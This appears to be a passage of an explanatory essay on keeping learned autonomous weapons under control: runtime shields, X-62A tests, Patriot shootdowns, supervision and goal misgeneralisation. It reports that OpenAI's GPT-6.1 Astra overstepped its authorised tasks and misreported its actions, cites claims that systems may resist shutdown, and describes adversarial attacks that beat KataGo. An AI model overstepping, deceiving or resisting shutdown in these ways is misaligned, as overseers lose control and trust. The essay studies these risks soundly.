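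Here x is the train's position, v its speed, T the longest time between decisions, A its acceleration and B its braking rate. At 20 m/s, with T at one second and both rates at 1 m/s², the train needs 241 metres of track. With 250 metres left, the network may choose either action, but with 240 it can only brake. Within that rule, it can learn to save time or energy.

A control barrier function allows finer corrections. Engineers write a function h(x) of the system's state x that is zero or more wherever the system is safe. A filter then finds the command u that keeps the system in the safe set and is closest to the network's own command, u_net:

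minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

The condition limits how fast the margin h may shrink, and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. Suppose h is the drone's distance from a boundary in metres and α is 0.1 per second. The drone may then approach at up to 50 m/s when it is 500 metres away and 10 m/s when it is 100 metres away, but not at all once it reaches the boundary. If the network's command would move the drone toward the boundary at 25 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the drone is 250 metres away. After that, the filter reduces only the drone's velocity toward the boundary.

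A fixed-wing drone can't slow to 10 m/s, let alone stop, so it has to turn away. Singletary and colleagues deal with this by combining a barrier function with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The radius of such a turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 30 m/s and 45 degrees of bank, that comes to about 92 metres. Their software, Guardrails, continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began the turn immediately. The smallest margin along that path serves as h, and it determines how much of the final command comes from the backup:

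u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

With β = 0.01 per metre, the backup contributes 5 per cent of the command when the margin is 300 metres, 37 per cent at 100 metres, and all of it at zero. Blending the two commands this way takes less computation than finding the smallest possible change to the pilot's command, and the pilot, human or learned, keeps some control until the aircraft reaches the limit.

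### Whether the network comes to depend on its guard

If engineers train a network with a guard in place, the network may never learn to behave safely without it. Hamilton and his co-authors, one of them from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested this by training 880 agents in 88 configurations, with ten random starting points for each. The agents controlled either a pendulum or a spacecraft docking with another in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s, while the guard enforced a speed limit that fell as it approached.

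Some agents trained without a guard and others with one. Of those with a guard, some received a small penalty each time it intervened. After training, the researchers tested each agent 100 times with the guard switched on and 100 times with it off. These are the success rates for one widely used training method, PPO, with a guard that predicted the backup controller's path:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with guard | Success without guard |
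| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Docking, 2D | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking, 3D | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the guard. Agents trained identically differed depending on their random starting point, and the penalty made dependence less likely without ruling it out. When the guard used a safe set engineers had defined in advance, the penalised agents docked in two dimensions about equally often with the guard (0.88) and without it (0.89).

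The results also give some support to the view that it is better to change the network. The most consistently good agents in the study had trained with no guard, only a penalty for breaking the safety limits. A guard seems to work best around a network that rarely tries to break those limits. In one version of the two-dimensional task, the researchers switched on a guard for agents that had trained with neither guard nor penalty, and it overruled them in 269 of 451 steps on average. It overruled agents that had trained with the penalty about once in 763 steps.

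Dependence is harmless as long as the guard works. Suppose the drone's guard fails in one mission in 1,000, and the network without it would attack a friendly vehicle in one mission in 100. If the two failures are independent, the drone will attack a friendly vehicle in one mission in 100,000. If the network depended on the guard and would attack a friendly vehicle in half of its missions without it, the rate would rise to one in 2,000. Both rates meet the ε of 0.001, but the second would exceed it if the guard failed more than twice as often as expected, for example because of enemy jamming.

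Some later work treats reliance on a guard as an advantage. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the network chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the guard and its penalty cut the average wait, the study's main performance measure, by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 on three simulated tasks, including one with a quadcopter. With a guard to catch errors, the network could wait longer between commands.

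In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents crossed a slippery grid containing lava. Shields that limited the risk to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent kept agents away from the lava's edge, and those agents scored highly early in training. An unshielded agent eventually scored reasonably well too, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. Such comparisons need some caution, because when Hamilton and his co-authors tried to replicate earlier studies of safe training under equal conditions, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

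### Shields that rely on estimates

The shield works because engineers know the train's braking rate. If they know only that the brakes are somewhere between poor and good, the shield has to be set for poor brakes, and the train runs slowly. Feng and colleagues let the shield measure the train's acceleration during the journey and relax the rule as its estimate of the braking rate improves. They also cover track whose gradient hasn't been mapped, where each measurement gives a reliable limit on the gradient at one place and a looser limit farther away.

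A shield often needs the probability that an action will lead to harm, which engineers have to estimate from trials. If 1,000 trials of an action produce no harm, the simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but at 95 per cent confidence the true risk could be as high as 0.37 per cent, nearly four times the drone's ε.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) bases the shield on the whole range of probabilities consistent with the data. The shield starts with a risk budget, say 1 per cent, and permits an action only if the expected risk afterwards stays within the budget under the worst probabilities in that range. Suppose an action may lead to a situation with an 8 per cent risk of harm and is otherwise harmless. If the best estimate of the chance of reaching that situation is 10 per cent, the expected risk is 0.8 per cent, and a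 shield that relies on the estimate allows the action. If the data are also consistent with a chance as high as 20 per cent, the worst-case risk is 1.6 per cent, and the robust shield blocks the action.

The team proves that any policy obeying the shield stays within the limit, provided that the true probabilities lie inside the estimated ranges. In the experiments, which included versions of Pacman and a media-streaming task, the robust shields kept to the limit. Shields built on best estimates often broke it when they had small or moderate amounts of data, even though their agents scored well. Because the robust shields were more cautious, their agents scored lower when data were scarce, and in one version of Pacman the team couldn't build a robust shield at all from the smallest samples. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, far too few to detect a small risk, so the proof is stronger evidence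 than the experiments. However, the proof applies only to the environment that the samples came from. If that environment is a simulator that misrepresents the battlefield, the proof doesn't show that the shield would keep to the limit in battle.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a learned estimate of future harm instead of an explicit model, so its bound on expected harm depends on how accurate that estimate is. This widens the range of problems a shield can handle, but it puts a learned component back into the shield.

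### The X-62A flight tests

The fullest test of external control on a military aircraft so far involves the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, reports that learned agents first flew it in December 2022. DARPA had started with simulated dogfights less than three years earlier.

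The agents learned to manoeuvre against an opponent by trial and error in "billions" of simulations, according to the programme's manager. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that those simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and that the team added such rules before the live flights.

A separate system on the aircraft monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The Air Current reports that this system dates from the late 1990s and that the school did not change it for the learned agents. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots". He still rated every test flight as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying, because he trusted the safety trips.

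This let engineers change the agents quickly. Over 12 flights against simulated opponents between December 1 and 16, 2022, they switched algorithms on board within minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). An official told the laboratory that the team could update agents with flight data and fly them again within hours without airworthiness problems. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

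In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots, coming within 2,000 feet of them. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI, but gives no figure for how often the separate automatic trips fired. Breaking Defense relays a claim from a DARPA video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. All of this comes from the programme's own staff, who also classified the results of the dogfights, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits reduced performance, or by how much.

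In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the same aircraft in five flights, with a human pilot at the controls. The pilot deliberately tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, and the software kept the aircraft between them. It completed all 14 planned tests. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick against a limit of 4 g, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The software's guarantee applies to its mathematical model, in which such an overshoot couldn't happen, but the real aircraft responded with an extra delay. An overshoot this small is no great danger at 4 g.

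Having a person try to break the limits is a demanding test, but a network may issue command sequences that no pilot would think of. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a similar guard with a learned controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The network flew the aircraft level towards another, and the guard had to steer it clear.

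Test planners seem reluctant to rely on only one guard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines the hazards of a hypothetical flight in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with another. The plan adds a geofence, automatic collision avoidance and a safety pilot ready to take over. It also includes tests of the guard with scripted commands in place of the network's.

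More recent X-62A work has moved on to evading missiles. The Aviationist (2026), drawing on a Lockheed Martin press release, reports that students at the school shaped an agent's training in hours. They also gave feedback on software that monitors whether an agent performs in flight as it did in simulation. Such a monitor could give early warning that the assumptions behind the agent no longer hold.

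The X-62A is less clear evidence about fratricide. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the aircraft has no real-world combat sensors and has not faced contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The aircraft's limits concern quantities such as load and altitude, which instruments measure well, but no instrument measures whether a truck is friendly. The safety trips also hand control to a person in the cockpit, whereas a cheap munition has nobody aboard to take over.

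### A no-fire zone for the drone

The drone's guard could block any attack that might reach a friendly unit, judging by the unit's last reported position. It has to allow for the reach of the warhead, the error in the report, and how far the unit may have driven since. For a warhead that is dangerous within 50 metres, a position error of up to 20 metres and a top speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), a report that is 60 seconds old gives a radius of

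50 m + 20 m + 15 m/s × 60 s = 970 m

The barrier function h is the distance from the aim point to the reported position, minus this radius. Without a new report, h shrinks by 15 metres every second even when nothing has moved. The radius has to account for the report's age at impact, so it must be another 300 metres larger for a drone that can't abort during a 20-second dive.

A circle with a radius of 970 metres covers almost 3 square kilometres. Suppose the 100 vehicles are in a square of 10 by 10 kilometres. Fifty are hostile and spread evenly, and the 50 friendly ones form ten platoons placed at random, each compact enough to report a single position. Allowing for overlap between zones, but ignoring the edges of the square, the zones cost roughly this much:

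| Age of reports | Radius | Share of area closed | Hostile vehicles off limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 220 m | 1.5% | 1 of 50 |
| 60 seconds | 970 m | 26% | 13 of 50 |
| 2 minutes | 1,870 m | 69% | 34 of 50 |
| 20 minutes | 18,070 m | 100% | 50 of 50 |

The original drone destroyed 40 hostile vehicles per mission, and δ allows for 4 fewer. With reports a minute old, it destroys about 10 fewer. To stay within δ, the zones can close only a tenth of the area, which limits their radius to about 580 metres and the age of reports to 34 seconds. If the 50 friendly vehicles were scattered instead of grouped, even one-minute reports would close over three-quarters of the area. The assumption that hostile vehicles are evenly spread is also optimistic, because those close to friendly vehicles are often the most urgent targets. A tank 500 metres from a friendly platoon would be off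 limits as soon as the report was 29 seconds old.

The calculation protects only the units on the guard's list. If each of the ten platoons has a 1 per cent chance of being missing from the list, at least one is missing in nearly 10 per cent of missions. A missing platoon has no zone, so its safety depends entirely on the network. If the network attacks such a platoon one time in ten, friendly forces come under attack in about one mission in 100, which is ten times the limit, even if the guard's geometry is perfect.

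An enemy can exploit the list too. A single false report of a friendly platoon would put almost 3 square kilometres off limits, perhaps around the enemy's own vehicles. The drone also carries the positions of the units it is meant to protect, so an enemy who recovered it intact could read them, as investigators read the target types from the Zaporizhzhia drone.

### Control by commanders

A commander can reverse the rule and allow attacks only inside a box that friendly units have orders to stay out of. The drone then doesn't need their locations. If no friendly forces are in the box, the risk of fratricide there is zero, regardless of what the network has learned or how poor its perception is.

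A time limit can keep the box safe even without a radio link. By the no-fire zone calculation, a friendly unit moving at 15 m/s from more than 18,070 metres away can't come within reach of the warhead in 20 minutes, so a drone that stays inside the box and shuts itself down after 20 minutes can't hit it. But the drone also can't help troops in contact with the enemy, because they are by definition close by.

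In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that commanders can exercise judgment before a weapon is launched. Her model is the advance care directive, in which a patient decides on medical treatment for a time when they may be unable to choose. In an "advance control directive", commanders would authorise a weapon's future actions after studying its behaviour in simulation, exercises and trials. They could slow down a simulation of a fast weapon to examine each decision, or speed up one of a submarine drone that does nothing for days. If something went wrong, investigators could compare the weapon's actions with what people had authorised.

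This is a plausible account of how people already control many weapons, and it lets them do the careful thinking when they have time for it. Devitt presents a method for drawing up such directives but doesn't specify what they should prohibit. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for the approach to work. A directive based on simulation won't protect against a fault that the simulator never revealed unless it also sets limits, such as the box, that hold however the network behaves.

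Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to supervise autonomous weapons effectively, as well as authorise their use beforehand, and to be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Supervisors could notice what nobody knew at launch, such as the platoon driving into the box by mistake. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes treating human control as a continuous quantity that a force measures throughout a mission and restores when it weakens.

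### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq tested human supervision of Patriot, an American air-defence system whose computer classifies objects on its radar and can recommend or carry out a launch. On March 23, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On April 2, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

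In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the Tornado. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad because they had to cover the many such missiles in use worldwide. The battery had also sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery had limited contact with headquarters because its own communications equipment was still in transit.

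People did decide to fire, but they had about a minute, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the system had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report and found that the system operated largely automatically, in a way suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the enemy made only nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms. An operator who had learned to trust the alarm would then have been wrong about three times in ten.

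Critics of human supervision can point out that a trained crew approved the launch against the Tornado. The crew's view of the aircraft came mainly from the same computer that had misclassified it, so their approval added little independent checking. Supporters can reply that the inquiries found specific, correctable faults, and that the Defense Science Board recommended involving operators more and providing new displays, software and training. Both sides have the facts right, but the supporters' reply holds only if the changes give operators a separate source of information and enough time to use it. People wrote Patriot's classification rules, so the shootdowns are evidence about supervision, not about learned networks.

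### Jammed links and short decisions

A person needs a working link to supervise a drone, and armed forces want autonomous drones partly because enemies jam links. Designers have to decide what the drone does when the link fails. If it holds fire, the enemy can stop its attacks by jamming the link. Such a drone, if it would destroy 40 hostile vehicles with a perfect link, destroys about 36 when the link is available for 90 per cent of its attacks, and any further loss exceeds δ.

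If the drone carries on without the link, it is unsupervised. Suppose a supervisor would prevent every attack on a friendly vehicle, and the drone alone would make at least one such attack in 10 per cent of missions, as in the earlier example with ten friendly vehicles. The link would have to work in 99 per cent of missions to bring the average risk down to ε. But R* surely has to cover heavy jamming, where the link never works, so R* stays at 10 per cent even with a supervisor.

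Even with a perfect link, a person may not have enough time to intervene. In the Swedish test of ALMA, about two minutes passed between the end of reconnaissance and the strike, roughly twice as long as the Patriot crew had. Some weapons are much faster, such as Devitt's example of automatic defences against incoming missiles, which have to respond before a person could understand what was happening. She argues that training can speed up practised reactions, but not the deliberate reasoning that a doubtful case requires.

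One person may also have to supervise many drones. If 20 drones each propose an attack every five minutes, the supervisor has 15 seconds per proposal. If examining a proposal properly takes 30 seconds, the supervisor can examine only half of them. If every attack needs approval, the other half lapse, and the force destroys about half as many vehicles. If attacks go ahead unless the supervisor vetoes them, half go ahead unexamined, and supervision can prevent at most about half of the attacks on friendly vehicles.

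Engineers could train a second network to imitate the supervisor's decisions. Xiang and colleagues describe an early version, in which a person blocked a learning agent's harmful actions until a trained classifier could take over. This removes the bottleneck, but the drone's supervisor is then another learned network, and someone has to establish how it will respond to a vehicle that was not in its training data.

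## The view that skill and fault cannot yet be separated

Some humanitarian organisations, campaigners and researchers find neither approach good enough, as does a company that builds some of the most capable networks. They think nobody can yet reliably remove or block a learned weapon's faults while keeping its skill, so armed forces shouldn't let such a weapon choose and attack targets by itself.

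### Who holds this view

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, state this view most bluntly: "We can't reliably control Autonomous Weapons Systems". Responding to a UN working draft on these weapons, they list nine risks and contrast each with an assumption they attribute to current thinking. They dispute the assumption that testing makes a weapon predictable, arguing that nobody understands the network's inner workings well enough. They also dispute the assumption that operators can always step in, arguing that a system may resist shutdown. They want states to regulate the classification algorithm itself as well as what the finished weapon does.

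Their evidence consists of arguments and invented scenarios. In one, a system told to reduce enemy presence by minimising the sound of gunfire starts attacking building sites and fireworks. In another, which they offer as an example of goal misgeneralisation, a surveillance drone that should follow enemy movements follows aid convoys. That could just as easily be a misreading, since a drone that mistakes an aid convoy for an enemy column may have the right goal. The difference matters for fixing the drone, because better images would help with a misreading but not with a wrong goal.

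Other specialists share the general worry. Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies from 2013 to 2023 in *Trust or Bust* and concluded that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons, because subsystems interact unpredictably and unexpected things happen in military operations. They also describe today's AI as brittle, meaning it can fail at a task only slightly different from the one it was designed for. They class more than half of the studies as position papers, so the review is better evidence of what specialists fear than of how often such weapons fail. Rajan and Badman (2025), of Harvard Medical School, add that poor reliability in unfamiliar environments also threatens military effectiveness, which gives commanders their own reason to care about it.

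Cummings, of George Mason University's engineering college, wants governments and other organisations to ban generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, from controlling any weapon. The ban would last until researchers can model and predict hallucinations, the false statements that these networks produce as fluently as true ones.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been asking for international rules for several years. In August 2026, ICRC president Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General Guterres renewed their joint call for a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The appeal doesn't set out a technical argument, and Fortune (2026) reports that it doesn't call for a blanket ban. According to Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, they want states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons aimed at people.

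The technical argument concerns the first type. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, points out that after launch a combatant may surrender, civilians may enter the area, or the weapon may meet a situation nobody anticipated. He asks how anyone can limit a weapon they can't predict. A geographic boundary limits where a weapon operates even if nobody can predict its behavior, but it doesn't protect a soldier who surrenders inside the boundary.

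Campaigners tend to mix technical and moral reasons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in 2012, wants social norms against autonomous killing by machines. In *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) links the danger of losing control to AI systems becoming harder to understand. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) argues that algorithms detect patterns but not context, and so can't recognise an act of surrender. She also cites a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. That accident is evidence about loss of control in general, since a broken communications link or a bug in ordinary code could have the same result.

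Anthropic is unusual in this group because it is judging its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He adds that such weapons need proper guardrails, "which don't exist today", so he doubts both the network and the controls around it. But he calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence, and says the Pentagon turned down an offer to work together on reliability. His statement contains no test results, but a company has little commercial reason to understate what its models can do.

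The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California struck down one version of that designation in August, and an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one in September (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and in November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

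### How training can produce the wrong goal

The technical case begins with the premise, also accepted by people who favour retraining, that engineers' intentions affect a network only through the scores and examples they use in training. Two networks that would behave identically in every training mission would get the same score, so the score does not favour the one with the intended goal.

The next step is that more than one goal usually fits the same record. The drone that learned to attack whatever moved was an extreme case, because no friendly vehicle in its simulator ever moved. Adding a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose friendly vehicles move in one training mission in 1,000, and in each of those missions a drone that attacks moving vehicles hits two friendly ones, at a penalty of 10 points each. Let α be the share of missions in which the two goals lead to different behaviour,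 and Δ the difference in score in such a mission. On average, the intended goal is ahead by

J(intended) − J(moving) = αΔ = 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 points

For a drone that scores 40 points per mission, the difference of 0.02 points is 0.05 per cent. If scores vary across missions with a standard deviation of 5 points, an average over 10,000 missions is still uncertain by about 0.05 points, more than twice the difference. Training does adjust the drone in response to bad missions when they occur, but these adjustments are weak compared with the others it makes.

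Counting attacks on friendly vehicles separately might not expose the problem, because an average of one such attack per 1,000 missions just meets the limit ε. On a front where friendly vehicles move in half of all missions, the same drone would attack its own side in that half.

A drone needs to fly, search and aim whichever of the two goals it has, so every training mission exercises those skills, but the goals call for different actions in only one mission in 1,000. The skills are therefore more likely than the intended goal to carry over to a new setting. A drone that lost both would probably crash or miss, but one that lost only the intended goal would hit the friendly column accurately.

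### Experiments on goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced this failure in simple video games. In one game, an agent ran and jumped through levels to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles and monsters. It had the skill the game required but had learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

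In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it could use. A drone could learn a similar habit if finding vehicles usually led to a high score in training. It might then spend its battery finding more vehicles when it should be attacking or returning to base.

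The team also found that placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of training levels made the failure much less common. This is encouraging, because a few counterexamples may be enough to correct a goal. But the researchers knew which counterexamples to add because they had chosen the false clue themselves. Engineers who train a weapon on thousands of hours of simulated combat don't know which false clues the simulations contain.

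Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that needs no such list. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, they prove that a network can come close to the highest possible average score and still have the wrong goal, for much the same reason as in the calculation above. They then consider training a policy to minimize its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's score in a situation and the best score any policy could get there. The drone that attacks moving vehicles has a regret of 20 points whenever friendly vehicles move, whether that happens in half of all missions or one in a million. A policy with a worst-case regret close to zero therefore can't have that goal.

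In practice, one program searches for situations where the learner's regret is high and adds them to the learner's training. In simple grid worlds, methods of this kind resisted learning the wrong goal better than ordinary training did, although they didn't always find the policy the theory describes. The argument from training therefore holds against the usual practice of maximising an average, but it is weaker against training that includes such a search, which is still limited to situations the simulator can produce.

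### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

An enemy can run the same kind of search for a different purpose. An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to exploit another network's weaknesses. In an early example, a simulated runner had to cross a line while a blocker tried to stop it. A new blocker, trained from scratch against a runner whose weights stayed fixed, learned to writhe on the ground, which made the runner fall over without being touched. The runner had probably learned to use its opponent's posture as a clue to its own balance, which worked as long as opponents stood up.

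The runner was difficult to repair. After retraining against the strange blocker, it beat that blocker but lost to the ordinary one. Training against both restored its performance, until another new blocker beat it. In a later project, a researcher trained the runner against an ordinary blocker half the time and against five hostile ones the other half, and the runner generally lost. The researcher attributed this to the runner having to defend against six opponents with a network no larger than each of theirs.

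*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) shows that a much stronger player can still lose to a weaker one. The researchers attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Their attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards.

In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. In the best-known attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked against other strong programs that the attacker had never trained against, and human experts learned to use it unaided to beat the programs.

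KataGo's average performance, J, was thus far above any human's, but its probability of failing in the worst context, R*, was close to 1. A military laboratory that tested the network only against ordinary opponents would have missed this weakness.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences that might repair such a program: training on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

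Go should be an easy case for a defender. Its rules never change, both players see the whole board, and engineers can generate as many games as their computing budget allows. A combat drone has none of these advantages. But a drone is harder to attack in other ways. The Go attackers practised repeatedly against a copy of the program they were attacking, so an enemy would need the drone's network or a similar one. A captured drone might provide that, as the unencrypted computers from Zaporizhzhia suggest. The enemy would also have to carry out the attack with real vehicles in front of a moving camera, and getting a drone to attack its own side is probably harder than getting it to miss.

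### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The runner and the Go programs faced a single opponent under clear rules, but developers of large general models have met a similar difficulty in commercial products. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for office work and programming that it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back. It also showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

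Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of safety and alignment that "there's a trade-off". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the habit of easing off when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. A persistent agent that finds one route closed looks for another, including when the first was closed on purpose.

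Mint adds that the UK's AI Security Institute found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulation. Skill and overstepping seem to have increased together in these models, but there are too few of them to conclude that the two must increase together.

This is the closest thing in commercial AI to a failed attempt at separation. A company with enormous resources and strong reasons to release its model could not get both the persistence it wanted and the restraint it required by its own deadline. But the published accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot compare them with an ε, and missing the company's standard in September doesn't mean a later version will miss it. The tests also worked as intended, catching the problem before release.

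The case provides little evidence about small munitions. A coding agent follows open-ended instructions for long periods and can use a wide range of tools, so it has many ways to exceed its authority. The tests also did not involve recognising a vehicle through a camera. The case is more relevant to a system like Scout AI's, in which a large model does the planning. Such a planner should find another route when a road is blocked, but stop if the blocked road marks the edge of the area it may attack.

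### In principle, or only with present methods

None of this shows that separation is impossible, although Colijn and Podar come close to claiming that when they write that "it is impossible to control or measure what we do not understand". The X-62A's safety trips are a counterexample, because they don't depend on anyone understanding the learned agents. So is confining a drone to a box with no friendly forces in it. Both examples are consistent with the weaker claim that people can't enforce a limit on something their instruments don't measure, such as which side a truck belongs to.

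The researcher who trained the runner against six blockers also argued that defending against adversarial policies is uncomputable in general, meaning that no procedure could do it for every possible agent and game. That would not settle whether one particular drone with a fixed network can be defended. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop, but engineers still prove that particular programs do.

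Separating skill from fault has one real limit in principle, which also applies to penalties in training. If no available information distinguishes a friendly vehicle from a hostile one, neither a guard nor a human gunner can tell them apart. Better sensors or position reports can supply the missing information. Similarly, if a training record fits two goals, developers can add missions in which the goals differ.

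The claim about present methods has much better support. None of the unlearning experiments kept the useful skill while reducing the forbidden behaviour to one mission in 1,000 in the worst context. The defended Go programs lost to new attackers, and OpenAI held back its model. Removed behaviour can also return after further training, and testing covers only a sample of the situations a weapon may encounter.

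A reply in War on the Rocks, written from the side of weapons developers, argues that setbacks are a normal part of designing weapons and that developers should respond by fixing the problems. It adds that if every admitted failure leads to calls to stop development, developers will become less open about failures and testing will suffer. This is a serious point, and OpenAI's announcement is an example of the openness that could be lost. But the argument applies to faults that testers have found and know how to fix, and the Go researchers found the fault in KataGo but could not fix it.

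The people who want prohibitions don't all depend on the technical argument to the same degree:

| Who | What they oppose | What would change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cummings | Generative AI in control of any weapon | A way to model and predict hallucinations |
| Amodei | Today's frontier models in fully autonomous weapons | More reliable models and working guardrails |
| ICRC, on unpredictable weapons | Autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict | Behaviour that people can predict |
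| ICRC, on weapons aimed at people | Machines that target human beings | Probably no technical advance |
| Stop Killer Robots | Autonomous killing by machines | Probably no technical advance |

Hehir gives one reason why progress might not satisfy campaigners. A machine that could reliably distinguish friend from foe could also pick out particular people or groups, so the skill that would prevent friendly fire would be useful for assassination and genocide. This objection would become stronger if engineers solved the separation problem.

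Going from "not yet" to a prohibition also requires a judgment about who should bear the risk in the meantime. Those who favour prohibition can point out that every copy of a drone carries the same network. A nervous gunner endangers the people near one gun, but a fault that makes 1,000 drones attack moving friendly columns would endanger the whole force in its first advance. Their opponents can answer that waiting is also dangerous if an enemy doesn't wait, and Russia is apparently already using drones that make the final choice of target. We can't tell from the technical evidence which risk is worse. It does suggest that a temporary ban should name a condition for ending it, as Cummings does, because otherwise the ban becomes permanent without anyone having argued that it should.

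### Why narrow weapons leave less room for a wrong goal

Much of the evidence so far comes from general models or from agents that learned to pursue a goal over many steps, but many weapons are much narrower. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that an operator can switch to automatic when too many missiles are coming in, and radar-guided missiles that find and destroy a radar with no human control after launch. The speaker concedes that such a missile might hit a radar on the roof of a school or hospital. Armed forces accepted that risk long ago, so a learned weapon should be compared with existing weapons as well as with a perfect one.

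In a modular drone such as ALMA, engineers can confine learning to the detector. A detector that processes one image at a time can't plan ahead or detect whether anyone is supervising it or trying to switch it off. Two of Colijn and Podar's nine risks, resistance to shutdown and good behaviour only under supervision, therefore hardly apply to it. The network's opacity still matters, and so does its loss of accuracy when the war changes and the training images become outdated.

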